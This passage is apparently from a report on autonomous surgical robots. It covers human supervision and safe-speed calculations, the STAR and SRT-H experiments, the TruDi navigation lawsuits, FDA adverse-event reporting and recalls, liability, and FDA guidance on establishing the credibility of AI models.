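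Designers can make many handovers predictable. *SurgeCount* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges at the end of an operation to help prevent one being left inside the patient. The robot checks its work at set points between subtasks, and if it has failed to pick up a sponge, it returns to a recoverable position and tries again. It still makes the same low-level mistakes, but fewer of them affect later steps. A robot that operates on tissue could have similar checkpoints before every clip and cut, when nothing is under tension and the surgeon has time to look.

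A robot can also signal for help too often. As with any other alarm, the hospital should track how often its stop signal is justified.

The team can borrow a habit from aviation, where one pilot says "I have control" and the other confirms it. During a handover, the robot should hold still, and the screen should show the current step, what each instrument is holding and why the robot stopped. The surgeon should say aloud who is in control before anything moves. Teams should rehearse this in a simulator, including cases in which the robot gives no warning.

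### How fast is too fast to supervise

A simple calculation shows whether a person can stop a tool before it does harm:

Safe speed = distance to the structure at risk ÷ (human reaction time + system delay + stopping time)

The values in this example are illustrative. Suppose the tool is 3 mm from a bile duct. The surgeon needs 0.7 seconds to notice a fault and press stop, the system takes 0.2 seconds to respond, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to stop moving. The total is 1 second, so the tool should move at no more than 3 mm per second. At 10 mm per second, it would travel 10 mm before stopping, 7 mm too far.

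| Illustrative case | Distance | Total time | Safe speed | Result at 10 mm per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon watching closely | 3 mm | 1 second | 3 mm per second | 7 mm too far |
| Surgeon looking at another screen | 3 mm | 3 seconds | 1 mm per second | 27 mm too far |
| Automatic stop, with no person involved | 3 mm | 0.1 seconds | 30 mm per second | Stops 2 mm short |
| Surgeon watching closely, more space around the tool | 20 mm | 1 second | 20 mm per second | Stops 10 mm short |

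The formula slightly overestimates the distance because the arm slows as it stops. But 0.7 seconds is the reaction time of an alert surgeon who recognises the fault at once, which is optimistic after twenty uneventful minutes.

Other errors reduce the margin. If registration may be wrong by 1 mm, only 2 mm of the distance is safe to count on, and the speed limit falls to 2 mm per second. If breathing also moves the duct towards the tool at 2 mm per second, that movement uses the whole allowance. No speed is then safe under human supervision alone, and the robot must either track the tissue or wait for a pause in breathing. Remote supervision reduces the margin further because network delay adds to the total response time.

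Slowing down often adds little time. A 100 mm cut takes 10 seconds at 10 mm per second and 33 seconds at 3 mm per second. A robot could also move quickly in open space and slow down as it approaches a duct or vessel, so a single speed limit for the whole operation makes little sense.

The calculation covers only errors that the surgeon can see. If the robot moves smoothly towards the wrong duct, nothing on the screen looks like a fault, so the surgeon has no cue to react to. That error has to be caught earlier, when the movement is approved.

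### From STAR to SRT-H

The best-known early experiment in autonomous soft-tissue surgery used the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which stitches cut ends of intestine together. In 2016, it operated on four live piglets while surgeons watched. According to Physics Today's *Surgical robot performs first autonomous procedure* (2016), it ran fully autonomously about 60% of the time. Its stitches were better spaced and tensioned than those of most surgeons, but it took twice as long. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* adds that the robot needed a large incision and considerable human guidance.

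By 2022, a new version of STAR could do the operation by keyhole surgery, again in four live pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that it placed stitches more consistently than expert surgeons. But *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that only about 66% of its stitches were right at the first attempt. A person approved the plan and STAR carried it out. The robot also needed specially marked tissue and a tightly controlled setting. According to The Robot Report, Axel Krieger, the Johns Hopkins engineer behind STAR, compared the work to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route.

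Krieger's group then tried to work without the map. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a da Vinci robot to do part of a gallbladder removal by imitating people. It learned from about 17 hours of recordings of people operating on 34 gallbladders taken from pigs. The recordings covered 17 steps, including gripping the gallbladder, clipping the duct and artery, and cutting between the clips. People also deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover.

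Every three seconds, SRT-H's planner processes the five most recent camera images and predicts whether the robot needs to correct itself. If not, it gives the next step in plain language, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. If so, it gives a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. A second network turns the instruction and the camera images into roughly the next two seconds of movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner predicted the next step with 97% accuracy and the need for a correction with 95%, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time.

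The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not encountered before, without human intervention. It corrected itself about six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows some of these corrections. In one, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once and the planner redirects it to a single tube. Others come after the clip applier overshoots its target or the gripper misses the gallbladder.

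These recoveries make supervision harder. A surgeon who watches SRT-H will see about six mistakes begin in each procedure and must decide each time whether to interrupt or let the robot recover. The surgeon can read the planner's instructions to see what the robot is about to attempt, and can override them by voice or touchscreen. But a wrong instruction can remain in effect for up to three seconds before the planner runs again, which is longer than the reaction time in the example above. Every mistake shown was still reversible. A robot can repeat a missed grasp but cannot undo a cut, so a surgeon's approval would be most valuable just before the scissors close.

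Eight successes are too few to show that the robot is reliable. A robot that failed in three out of ten procedures would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Long procedures also leave little room for error because, according to the project page, each step depends on the ones before it. A robot that got each step right 99% of the time would complete all 17 steps without a failure in only about 84% of operations.

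The other limits are practical. The robot worked only on dead tissue, though it coped with red dye that imitated blood. People loaded the clips and changed the instruments. The cameras on the robot's wrists were too bulky for keyhole ports. SRT-H moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but was about 41% slower, and in that comparison its instruments only mimicked the steps so that the surgeon could work on the same tissue. The team planned to add uncertainty estimates, so this version had no signal for low confidence. Because nobody had to take over, the trials did not test how well a surgeon would do it.

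ZME Science puts SRT-H at level 4 on the autonomy scale. Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy", which fits better because the robot did one stage of an operation with human help between steps.

### Later animal work and the first patients

Since then, the Chinese company Shanghai MedBot has reported a gallbladder removal by its Toumai robot in a pig trial meant to deal with blood flow and movement. *No Hands on Deck*, an article on autonomous surgery by the law firm Mewburn Ellis, relays the company's claims that the AI trained on 23,000 recorded operations and that the robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt, needing minor corrections to finish the rest. The company says the system still needs safety testing and has no approval for use in people. The 88% figure comes from the company's own trial, but it looks believable beside STAR's 66% of stitches.

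Some tasks may suit autonomy better than soft-tissue dissection. Yang and colleagues describe a robot that steered a needle through the airways to small growths deep in the lung. It achieved clinically useful accuracy in living subjects and did better than people on tissue outside the body. In this task, the airway walls limit where the tool can go, and doctors have usually chosen the target beforehand.

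Autonomous functions in patients have mostly begun with bone and teeth. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a robot that placed dental implants in a patient with a surgically rebuilt upper jaw. The robot planned each implant's position, angle and depth from a scan, tracked small head movements with infrared cameras, and drilled the bone before placing the implants. Like the knee robot in the Indian trial, it had a rigid target to track, which soft-tissue surgery does not offer.

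Eye surgery may be next. Horizon Surgical Systems, a UCLA spinoff, has completed the first human trial of robot-assisted cataract surgery, with the surgeon at a control station (UCLA Samueli, *UCLA Research Leads to World's First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery*, 2025). According to *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, from the European society of cataract surgeons (ESCRS), AI continuously identifies the tissues in the eye and guides the robot's arms, and the company expects more automation as its models improve. For now, the system assists a surgeon and does not remove cataracts on its own.

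Patients will probably have to wait for autonomous soft-tissue surgery. John McGrath, who chairs the NHS committee on surgical robots in England, called the SRT-H results impressive but told reporters that clinical use was still years away. Nuha Yassin of the Royal College of Surgeons of England said the next step was to explore how to bring the findings safely into a pilot study in humans.

### Who does what in the room

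In robotic surgery, the surgeon may sit at a console several metres from the patient, while an assistant and a nurse stand at the bedside and the anaesthetist works around the robot's arms. If the robot does some steps by itself, each of these people needs a defined role in supervising it.

The surgeon approves each step and watches the camera image. The bedside assistant watches the parts of the robot outside the body, which the console doesn't show, and must know how to remove the instruments by hand if the power fails. The anaesthetist monitors blood pressure, since a fall may be the first sign of bleeding outside the camera's view. Someone should have instruments ready for an open operation. The team can agree on these roles, and on a word that means stop, during the safety pause that already takes place before the first cut.

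The King's College London survey proposes that only authorised users should be able to give a robot voice commands, to prevent accidents. That is right for commands that start a movement, but anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot, because a needless stop usually delays the operation by seconds, while the patient may lose an organ if a necessary stop is missed. This works only if the stop leaves the robot in a safe state.

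The survey's proposal for sharing information is less convincing. It suggests sending the AI's options to the surgeon, who then instructs the rest of the team, so that the chain of command stays clear. But it also warns that surgeons who see themselves as the only decision-makers have caused catastrophes by ignoring colleagues' concerns. A nurse who can't see the robot's plan can't point out that it is for the wrong side of the body, so the whole team should see the plan, with one person responsible for approving it.

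The survey expects scrub nurses to supervise robots that hand over instruments, and new specialists to calibrate and monitor the machines. For now, this would add work. In *RoboAssist*, the robot completed 86% of tasks with several objects, so a nurse would have to step in on about one task in seven. If a hospital cut a nursing post because it had bought such a robot, it would lose the person who catches the robot's failures.

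Some teams will have supervisors in another building. Yang and colleagues imagine a local hospital where a robot clears a clot from a stroke patient's brain while a distant specialist watches. The local staff would need training in how and when to intervene, because only they could treat the patient if the connection failed. Yang and colleagues would automate only the hardest part, steering through the blood vessels, and leave the initial entry into the vessel to local staff.

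### What to tell the patient

HuffPost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* (2026), a Greek feature on autonomous surgery, raises the question of what a consent form should say about a robot that operates by itself. The King's College London survey separates how far AI is involved in the operation from whether anyone may reuse the patient's data for research or product development. A patient should be able to accept AI involvement and still refuse data reuse.

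A patient needs to know which steps the robot will do without anyone at the controls, who will watch it, and what happens if it stops. The surgeon should also say how many such operations the team has done, whether the evidence comes from patients or animals, and what the alternative is, usually the same operation done by hand.

The survey proposes that consent be a continuing process that patients can change during their care. That works for the use of their data, but a patient under anaesthetic can't reconsider a robot's new plan. Consent should therefore state the limits on what the robot may do and allow the surgeon to abandon the robotic part at any time. If the robot proposes something outside those limits, the surgeon should treat it like any other unplanned procedure and go ahead only if waiting would endanger the patient.

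### Who has the final say

Most authors want the surgeon to remain the final decision-maker. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a July 2026 review, surgeons keep authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. The King's College London survey argues that AI is unlikely to decide alone, partly because it will struggle with emergencies and unusual patients, and partly because surgeons usually understand the situation best. It adds that human decisions make liability clearer, though this benefits lawyers and hospitals more than patients.

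However, supervision of fast actions is arguably nominal, because a surgeon who can't stop the tool in time isn't deciding anything during the movement. The speed calculation supports this for any movement that would reach the point of harm in less than about a second. The survey itself cites evidence that people and AI working together perform worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions.

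The surgeon can therefore control a fast movement only before it starts, when there is time to change the plan, set the boundary and speed, and approve the cut. Laser eye surgery already works this way. The surgeon plans the treatment, and a tracker interrupts the laser if the eye moves too far, because nobody could judge each pulse.

Surgeons who cut by hand can't stop instantly either, and nobody asks a colleague to supervise their every movement. But surgeons know what they mean to do and can feel a movement going wrong, while a supervisor first has to recognise someone else's mistake. Still, if trials showed that a fast robot injured fewer patients than surgeons do, requiring that a person be able to interrupt every movement would itself cause injuries. The evidence is far from showing this. *From the operating room to the cloud*, an October 2026 review, notes that the case for autonomous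 surgery still rests mainly on preclinical work. Until trials do show it, a surgeon should do by hand any dangerous step that a robot would perform too fast for a person to interrupt and without an automatic stop.

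## Reporting harm and deciding who answers for it

When a surgeon suspects that software contributed to an injury, the hospital has to preserve the evidence, warn whoever can prevent a repeat, and decide whether to keep using the tool. Patients and courts may later ask who was responsible. A navigation system for sinus surgery is the best-known example of how hard these questions are to answer.

### The TruDi case

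TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. These surgeons work close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood, so an error of a few millimetres can be disastrous. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, had sold the system for about three years when it announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. According to the February 2026 Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

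Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. A surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

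Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty in June 2022, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. She alleges in her suit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a clot. In court, her lawyer cited Dean's records as evidence that he did not realise how close he was to the artery. More than a year later, Ralph said she still found it hard to walk without a brace. Dean performed the same kind of operation on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. According to her suit, her carotid artery "blew" and she had a stroke that day.

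Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems, and that it set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these allegations, and a protective order covers the supporting documents. The company paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment.

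Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024. Integra replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link to any injury.

Both suits were still under way when Reuters published its investigation. The rulings so far concern procedure. In June 2024, the Texas Court of Appeals told the trial court to withdraw an order in Ralph's favour (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). In February 2026, a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in what appears to be Fernihough's case to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves (Mealey's, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns*, 2026).

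Whether the AI caused any of the injuries remains unknown. The AI feature that Acclarent described finds anatomy and plots a path, while most of the complaints concern the displayed position of the instrument, which depends on tracking and registration. The AI could still have contributed, since an update that adds one function can disturb another. But TruDi has also had position errors that need no AI to explain them:

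- Before it added AI, Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments because faulty calibration made the screen show the tip at the wrong angle (Consumer Recalls USA's *Acclarent, Inc. recalls TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS070Z, 70 Degree Tip Angle*).
- In September 2023, it recalled 141 units because the screen could show the tip of certain curettes, which are scraping instruments, in the wrong place (RegDataLab's *Z-0127-2024 Class II Ongoing*). The stated risks included fluid leaks and damage to the base of the skull.
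- In October 2025, Integra recalled an adapter that could make the system less accurate than specified when surgeons used it with certain patient trackers (AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026*).

None of the stated reasons for these recalls mentions AI. This weakens the theory that AI was to blame, but not the claim that the product was defective, because a patient can win a case about a wrong display without proving which part of the software produced it.

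### Who has to report, and when

US law divides the duty to report between the hospital and the maker, as FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death the device may have contributed to | The FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | The maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
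| Hospital | A malfunction that caused no serious harm | Nobody, though it may tell the FDA voluntarily | None |
| Maker | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | The FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Maker | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | The FDA | 5 working days |

Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of their reports of deaths and serious injuries.

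A device maker must report within 30 days of learning of information, from any source, that "reasonably suggests" its device may have contributed to harm, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. Nobody has to prove the cause first, and a report is not legally an admission of fault, so a hospital gains nothing by finishing its own investigation before it reports.

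Reporting is weakest for near misses. Suppose the screen shows an instrument inside the eye socket while the surgeon can see it in the nose. If the surgeon ignores the screen and finishes safely, the hospital has no legal duty to tell anyone. It should still tell the maker, because the maker must then decide whether the malfunction is reportable, and because another surgeon may not notice the same error and may injure a patient.

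An incident report should state that the device uses AI and give the software version. Device nomenclature has no AI-specific codes, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains, so researchers looking for AI incidents have to sort through many reports by hand.

### Why the reports can't establish a cause or a rate

The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. It publishes them in a database called MAUDE, which it planned to replace in 2026 with a system that also covers drugs and vaccines. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns against using the reports to estimate how often harm occurs, judge whether it is becoming more common, or compare the safety of devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, nobody has verified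 that the device caused the event, and the data don't show how often clinicians used the device.

The TruDi figures illustrate the last problem. Reports rose from eight in about three years to 100 in about four, roughly a ninefold increase in the annual rate. The risk per operation may have risen ninefold if surgeons used the system equally often after 2021, or not at all if they used it nine times as often. The number of reports is not enough to tell which happened. Two people may also report the same incident, and news of a lawsuit may prompt others to report old ones.

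The cause is no easier to establish. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, and only about 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may include both broken cables and AI errors that the reporter did not recognise. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event, but outsiders cannot check that from the reports.

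Device makers' own reports of harm are often late or incomplete. Alyssa Zhou and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, examined 6,308 "summary reports", in which a maker describes many events at once, and found that 55% missed the 30-day deadline. In 57%, the maker identified no problem with the device or its use, and wrongly completed forms hid 11,902 events, according to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026). The FDA announced in 2019 that it was ending an older summary programme but continued the practice through unpublished exemptions, according to Kenner (2026) in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*.

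About nine in ten events in those summaries involved high-risk devices, and few surgical AI products are in that class. Moderate-risk devices have a related gap, because many of their makers are allowed to group certain malfunctions into quarterly summaries. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 AI devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and 552 of them were eligible for this summary reporting.

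The reports are still useful as warnings. Several similar accounts of a misplaced instrument tip are a good reason to test the display, even if half of them turn out to be wrong. But the FDA now has fewer people to do the testing. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for assessing such software left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

### What recalls show

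A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than an injury report, because the maker has acknowledged that something needs correcting. The maker may correct the device where it is, for example with a software update, rather than take it back.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 FDA-authorised AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost function for 44. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards.

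Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of authorisation, which the researchers describe as about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. The 43% is a share of recalls, and 96.6% of the devices were not recalled in their first year. The count also treats each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, so one fault can appear several times. Because many AI devices were new, the study could observe their early recalls but not yet their late ones, which raises the early share.

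Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7. The study counted any test on patient data as validation, whether it used old records or a new trial. The association is plausible, since testing on real patients can expose a measurement error before sale. But devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall, and the study did not adjust for how many units each company sold or how closely the company looked for faults. More people have the chance to find a defect in a widely used device. The data also leave out software fixes that makers did not label as recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's figures.

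Ren and colleagues studied much the same devices but followed each one from authorisation to its first recall. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference shrank after adjustment for other features. Devices whose documents did not say whether there had been a study had a 39% higher hazard of recall, but the data were compatible with anything from a 16% reduction to more than a threefold increase. Hardware mattered much more. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, against 2.1% of standalone software.

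Surgical robots and navigation systems belong to the first group, so hospitals should plan for recalls. But neither study can show that AI caused the faults, that the faults injured anyone, or that more testing would have prevented them. Buyers have good reason to insist on a local test when validation is missing, though its absence is a weak basis for predicting which product will fail.

### What the hospital should save, and when to suspend the tool

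Once the patient is safe, the evidence can disappear quickly. A nurse restarts the system for the next case, or the vendor installs an update overnight. Someone on duty therefore needs the authority to take the equipment out of use and save:

- the full software version, down to the build. The 2023 TruDi recall applied to builds 2.3.1.144 and 2.3.1.166, according to the FDA's record, so a note that says "version 2.3" would not settle whether it covered the device
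- the model, revision and lot number of every instrument, adapter and tracker
- the patient's scan, the registration and the result of any accuracy check
- what the screen displayed, preferably as a recording
- the log of alarms, approvals and overrides, with times
- a written account from each member of the team, before they compare memories.

The clocks on the robot, the video recorder and the anaesthetic monitor may differ by minutes, so staff should note the difference before switching anything off. The maker's engineers probably have to examine the device, but the maker has an interest in what they find, so the hospital should copy the data before the device leaves. If only the maker can read the logs, the purchase contract needs to give the hospital a right of access, because that will be hard to negotiate after an injury.

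The EU's AI Act would require hospitals to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short for this purpose. Ralph's operation was in June 2022, and her case was still open in 2026.

If the hospital set its switch-off conditions before release, serious harm after a wrong output already triggers a suspension. Someone other than the vendor or the surgeon involved should then decide how much to suspend. If the fault is clearly in one instrument, the hospital can withdraw that instrument. If nobody knows the source, it should suspend the system in every operating room, since the rooms probably all run the same software. Suspension leaves surgeons without a guide near the eyes and brain, but most sinus operations can wait.

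Before returning the system to use, staff can touch known points on a model skull with each instrument and check that the display shows the correct positions. This test will find a constant error but may miss an intermittent one. Even after 50 operations without a repeat, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. The hospital should also check its equipment against open recalls, of which there may be many. Lee, Kramer and colleagues counted 182 recalls, and 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

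The patient should hear early that software was involved, even if nobody yet knows whether it was at fault.

### Who may have to pay

An injured patient in the United States can usually make claims against several parties at once, and each claim requires different proof.

A surgeon is negligent if they took less care than a reasonably careful surgeon would have and this caused the injury. Following or overruling the software does not by itself decide whether the surgeon was negligent. The dispute will be about what a careful surgeon would have checked, such as whether the screen showed the probe in the right place when it touched a known landmark.

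A hospital normally answers for the negligence of its employees, a rule called vicarious liability. Many American surgeons are not hospital employees, so a patient may instead argue that the hospital was itself careless because it bought the AI tool without testing it, skipped the training or ignored a recall.

The maker faces product liability. Under strict liability, the patient has to show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The defect may lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker generally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, so a clear warning in the manual can shift responsibility to the surgeon. Many states protect companies that only sold a product someone else made, which is why Acclarent's claim to be merely the distributor matters.

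Federal preemption can block claims against a device's maker altogether, because a state court cannot impose requirements on the device that conflict with the FDA's. The US Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance gives makers little protection of this kind, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval gives them a great deal. In September 2026, a federal judge in Texas found that preemption barred a family's claims over a heart device but gave the family 28 days to amend them, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective Heart Device Caused Death, Allows Amendment* (2026).

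Most surgical AI reaches the market through the 510(k) route, so patients can usually sue its makers. That could change if greater autonomy pushes robots into premarket approval, which requires better evidence from makers but also makes them harder to sue. The surgeon and the hospital would then be the easiest to sue, even though the surgeon would control less of the operation.

Few new laws directly address who answers for harm involving clinical AI. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still blame one another. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows clinicians to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review the records it creates, so a patient's lawyer can ask whether they did. The European Union's revised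 Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts may presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence.

The table roughly shows how an investigation's findings affect who may be held liable. Harm can have more than one cause, and in many states a jury divides responsibility by percentage.

| Finding | Most exposed | Evidence that would decide it |
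|---|---|---|
| The display was wrong although the team had set it up correctly | Maker | The saved software build, tested on a model |
| The surgeon skipped the accuracy check in the instructions | Surgeon | The set-up log and the team's accounts |
| The hospital kept using an instrument under recall | Hospital | The recall notice and the lot number |
| The maker changed the software without telling the hospital | Maker | The update log and the contract |
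| Nobody in the room had learned how to take over from the robot | Hospital, and possibly the maker | Training records |

### Does the human in the loop just take the blame?

Some critics think that human oversight mainly protects companies. A maker or hospital can require a clinician to approve an output the clinician cannot realistically check, then cite the approval if a patient is injured. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

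Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the heart monitor incidents. Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the most common reported problem was use that differed from what the maker expected. Both descriptions place the fault with the user, even when a confusing screen or poor instructions led to the mistake. Some surgeons will also supervise tools that move too fast for them to stop.

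The TruDi suits fit the criticism less well. Both are against Acclarent, and Fernihough's other defendants are manufacturers. Her lawyers say the surgeon warned the company. Two unfinished cases about one product are weak evidence, but they show that patients' lawyers do not always sue the surgeon.

The usual reply to the critics is that someone must be accountable for harm, and software cannot be. Under the American Medical Association's guidance, AI should not operate without oversight by a human professional, Healthcare Brew reports. The companies' replies over TruDi support this argument. Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra, Integra denied any link, and Acclarent said it was only the distributor. If the hospital is just as unclear about who is responsible, nobody has the job of saving the log, calling the manufacturer or stopping the next operation.

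This is a good argument for naming someone who must investigate, explain and act, but it does not show that the same person should pay or be punished. That is fair only if the person had the information, time and authority to decide differently. A surgeon who could have compared the display with a visible landmark and did not is responsible for the decision to continue. But if the display was a few millimetres out in a place the surgeon could not see, and had passed every check, the surgeon's approval added no protection and the fault lies elsewhere.

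A hospital can put this division of responsibility in writing before anyone is hurt. The surgeon answers for the set-up check and the decision to proceed, a named manager answers for versions, recalls and suspensions, and the maker answers for accuracy within its stated limits. The contract can also require the maker to cover claims arising from faults a surgeon could not have detected. If the maker refuses, that is useful evidence of how far it trusts its product.

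Holding the maker liable for the system's errors may lead surgeons to watch less carefully, though they would still be responsible for every check they could make. Blaming surgeons for those errors seems riskier. A surgeon who expects to be blamed for every wrong display has a strong reason not to report one that did no harm, and the same fault may then affect the next patient.

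## Showing that an AI model can be trusted as evidence for a drug

A hospital often learns that a surgical tool is unreliable from false alarms, complaints or an injury. A drug company that uses AI to produce evidence has to show in advance that the model is reliable enough, because a regulator may rely on the model's output in a decision that affects everyone who takes the drug. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) sets out seven steps for doing this. The steps are meant to establish what the agency calls credibility, which is trust in a model's performance for a particular purpose, based on evidence the company collects.

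The guidance covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, from animal research to manufacturing and monitoring after approval. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes tools that only save the company work, such as software that helps write a submission, provided they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

Almost two years later, the guidance is still a draft, and the FDA's web page marks it "Not for implementation". FDA guidance does not bind companies, so even a final version would only make recommendations. Marty Makary, the commissioner who promoted AI inside the agency, has since stepped down, but PharmaVoice reported in July 2026 that the policy on companies' own use of AI had not changed. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*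 that the FDA's drug centre also plans guidance on checking AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and industry agree common standards, adopted a final guideline called M15 on 29 January 2026. The guideline covers models used in drug development, expressly including AI models. A company that ignores the FDA's draft because it isn't final will therefore still face similar expectations about testing a model and disclosing its limits.

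### Question, context of use and risk

In step 1, the company writes down the question that the model will help to answer. The FDA gives two invented examples. In the first, a sponsor is testing Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after the dose, and the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor now wants a model to identify low-risk participants so that they can go home. In the second, a manufacturer of Drug B, an injection, wants an AI camera system to check the fill level of every vial.

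In Step 2, the company defines the context of use, meaning what the model will do and how much the decision will depend on it. The company also has to state what other evidence it will use. With Drug A there is none, because the model's output alone determines who goes home. With Drug B, staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release.

In step 3, the company works out the model risk from two ratings. Model influence is how much of the decision rests on the AI output compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the result of a wrong decision would be. The FDA wants companies to rate the consequence as if there were no model, since a participant who has the reaction at home is in the same danger whether a doctor or an algorithm sent them home.

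| | Drug A: who can go home? | Drug B: are the vials full enough? |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Sorts participants into low and high risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values | Looks for wrong fill levels in images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Measured volume in a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High, because a participant could have the reaction far from proper treatment | High, because a wrong volume can lead to dosing errors |
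| Model risk | High | Medium |

The Drug B example shows how a company can lower the risk by keeping a second source of evidence, without improving the model. But measuring a sample of vials catches some errors better than others. If the camera misreads every vial because the lighting has changed, the sample will probably reveal it. If one vial in 200 is underfilled and staff measure 20 vials, the sample has about a 90% chance of containing none of the underfilled ones. For those vials, the model is effectively the only check, so its influence is high. A company should therefore ask which of the model's errors the other evidence would catch before it rates the model's influence as low.

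### The plan, the tests and the verdict

Step 4 is a plan for establishing that the model is credible. It describes the model, the data that developers used to build it, and the tests it must pass. Riskier models need more detail. The FDA may ask for very little about some low-risk models, but it may ask for everything on its list and more about high-risk ones.

The test data should be independent of the data used to build the model, for example from another trial or health system. Otherwise the model can score well because it has already learned from the same patients. The company should also give a confidence interval for every performance measure, so that reviewers can distinguish a result based on 30 patients from one based on 3,000.

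If a person will work with the model, the FDA wants the company to test the two together. Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 dangerous cases and a physician reviews its output. The physician might catch eight of the ten, or none, or might dismiss some correct warnings. The company cannot calculate their combined accuracy from the model's accuracy alone, and a plan that only mentions a human reviewer does not provide the evidence the FDA has asked for.

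Step 5 is to carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the agency. In step 6, the company reports the results and every departure from the plan, so a team can't quietly change the test after a disappointing result. The company may include the report in its application or keep it for inspectors. Companies generally keep paperwork on post-approval safety monitoring themselves, so outsiders might not see it until an inspection.

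In step 7, the company and the FDA consider whether the model is good enough for its context of use. If either finds that it is not, the company can:

- use other evidence as well, so that less depends on the model
- test the model more rigorously, or develop it further with more data
- add controls that reduce the risk
- choose a different modelling approach
- narrow the context of use, or give it up.

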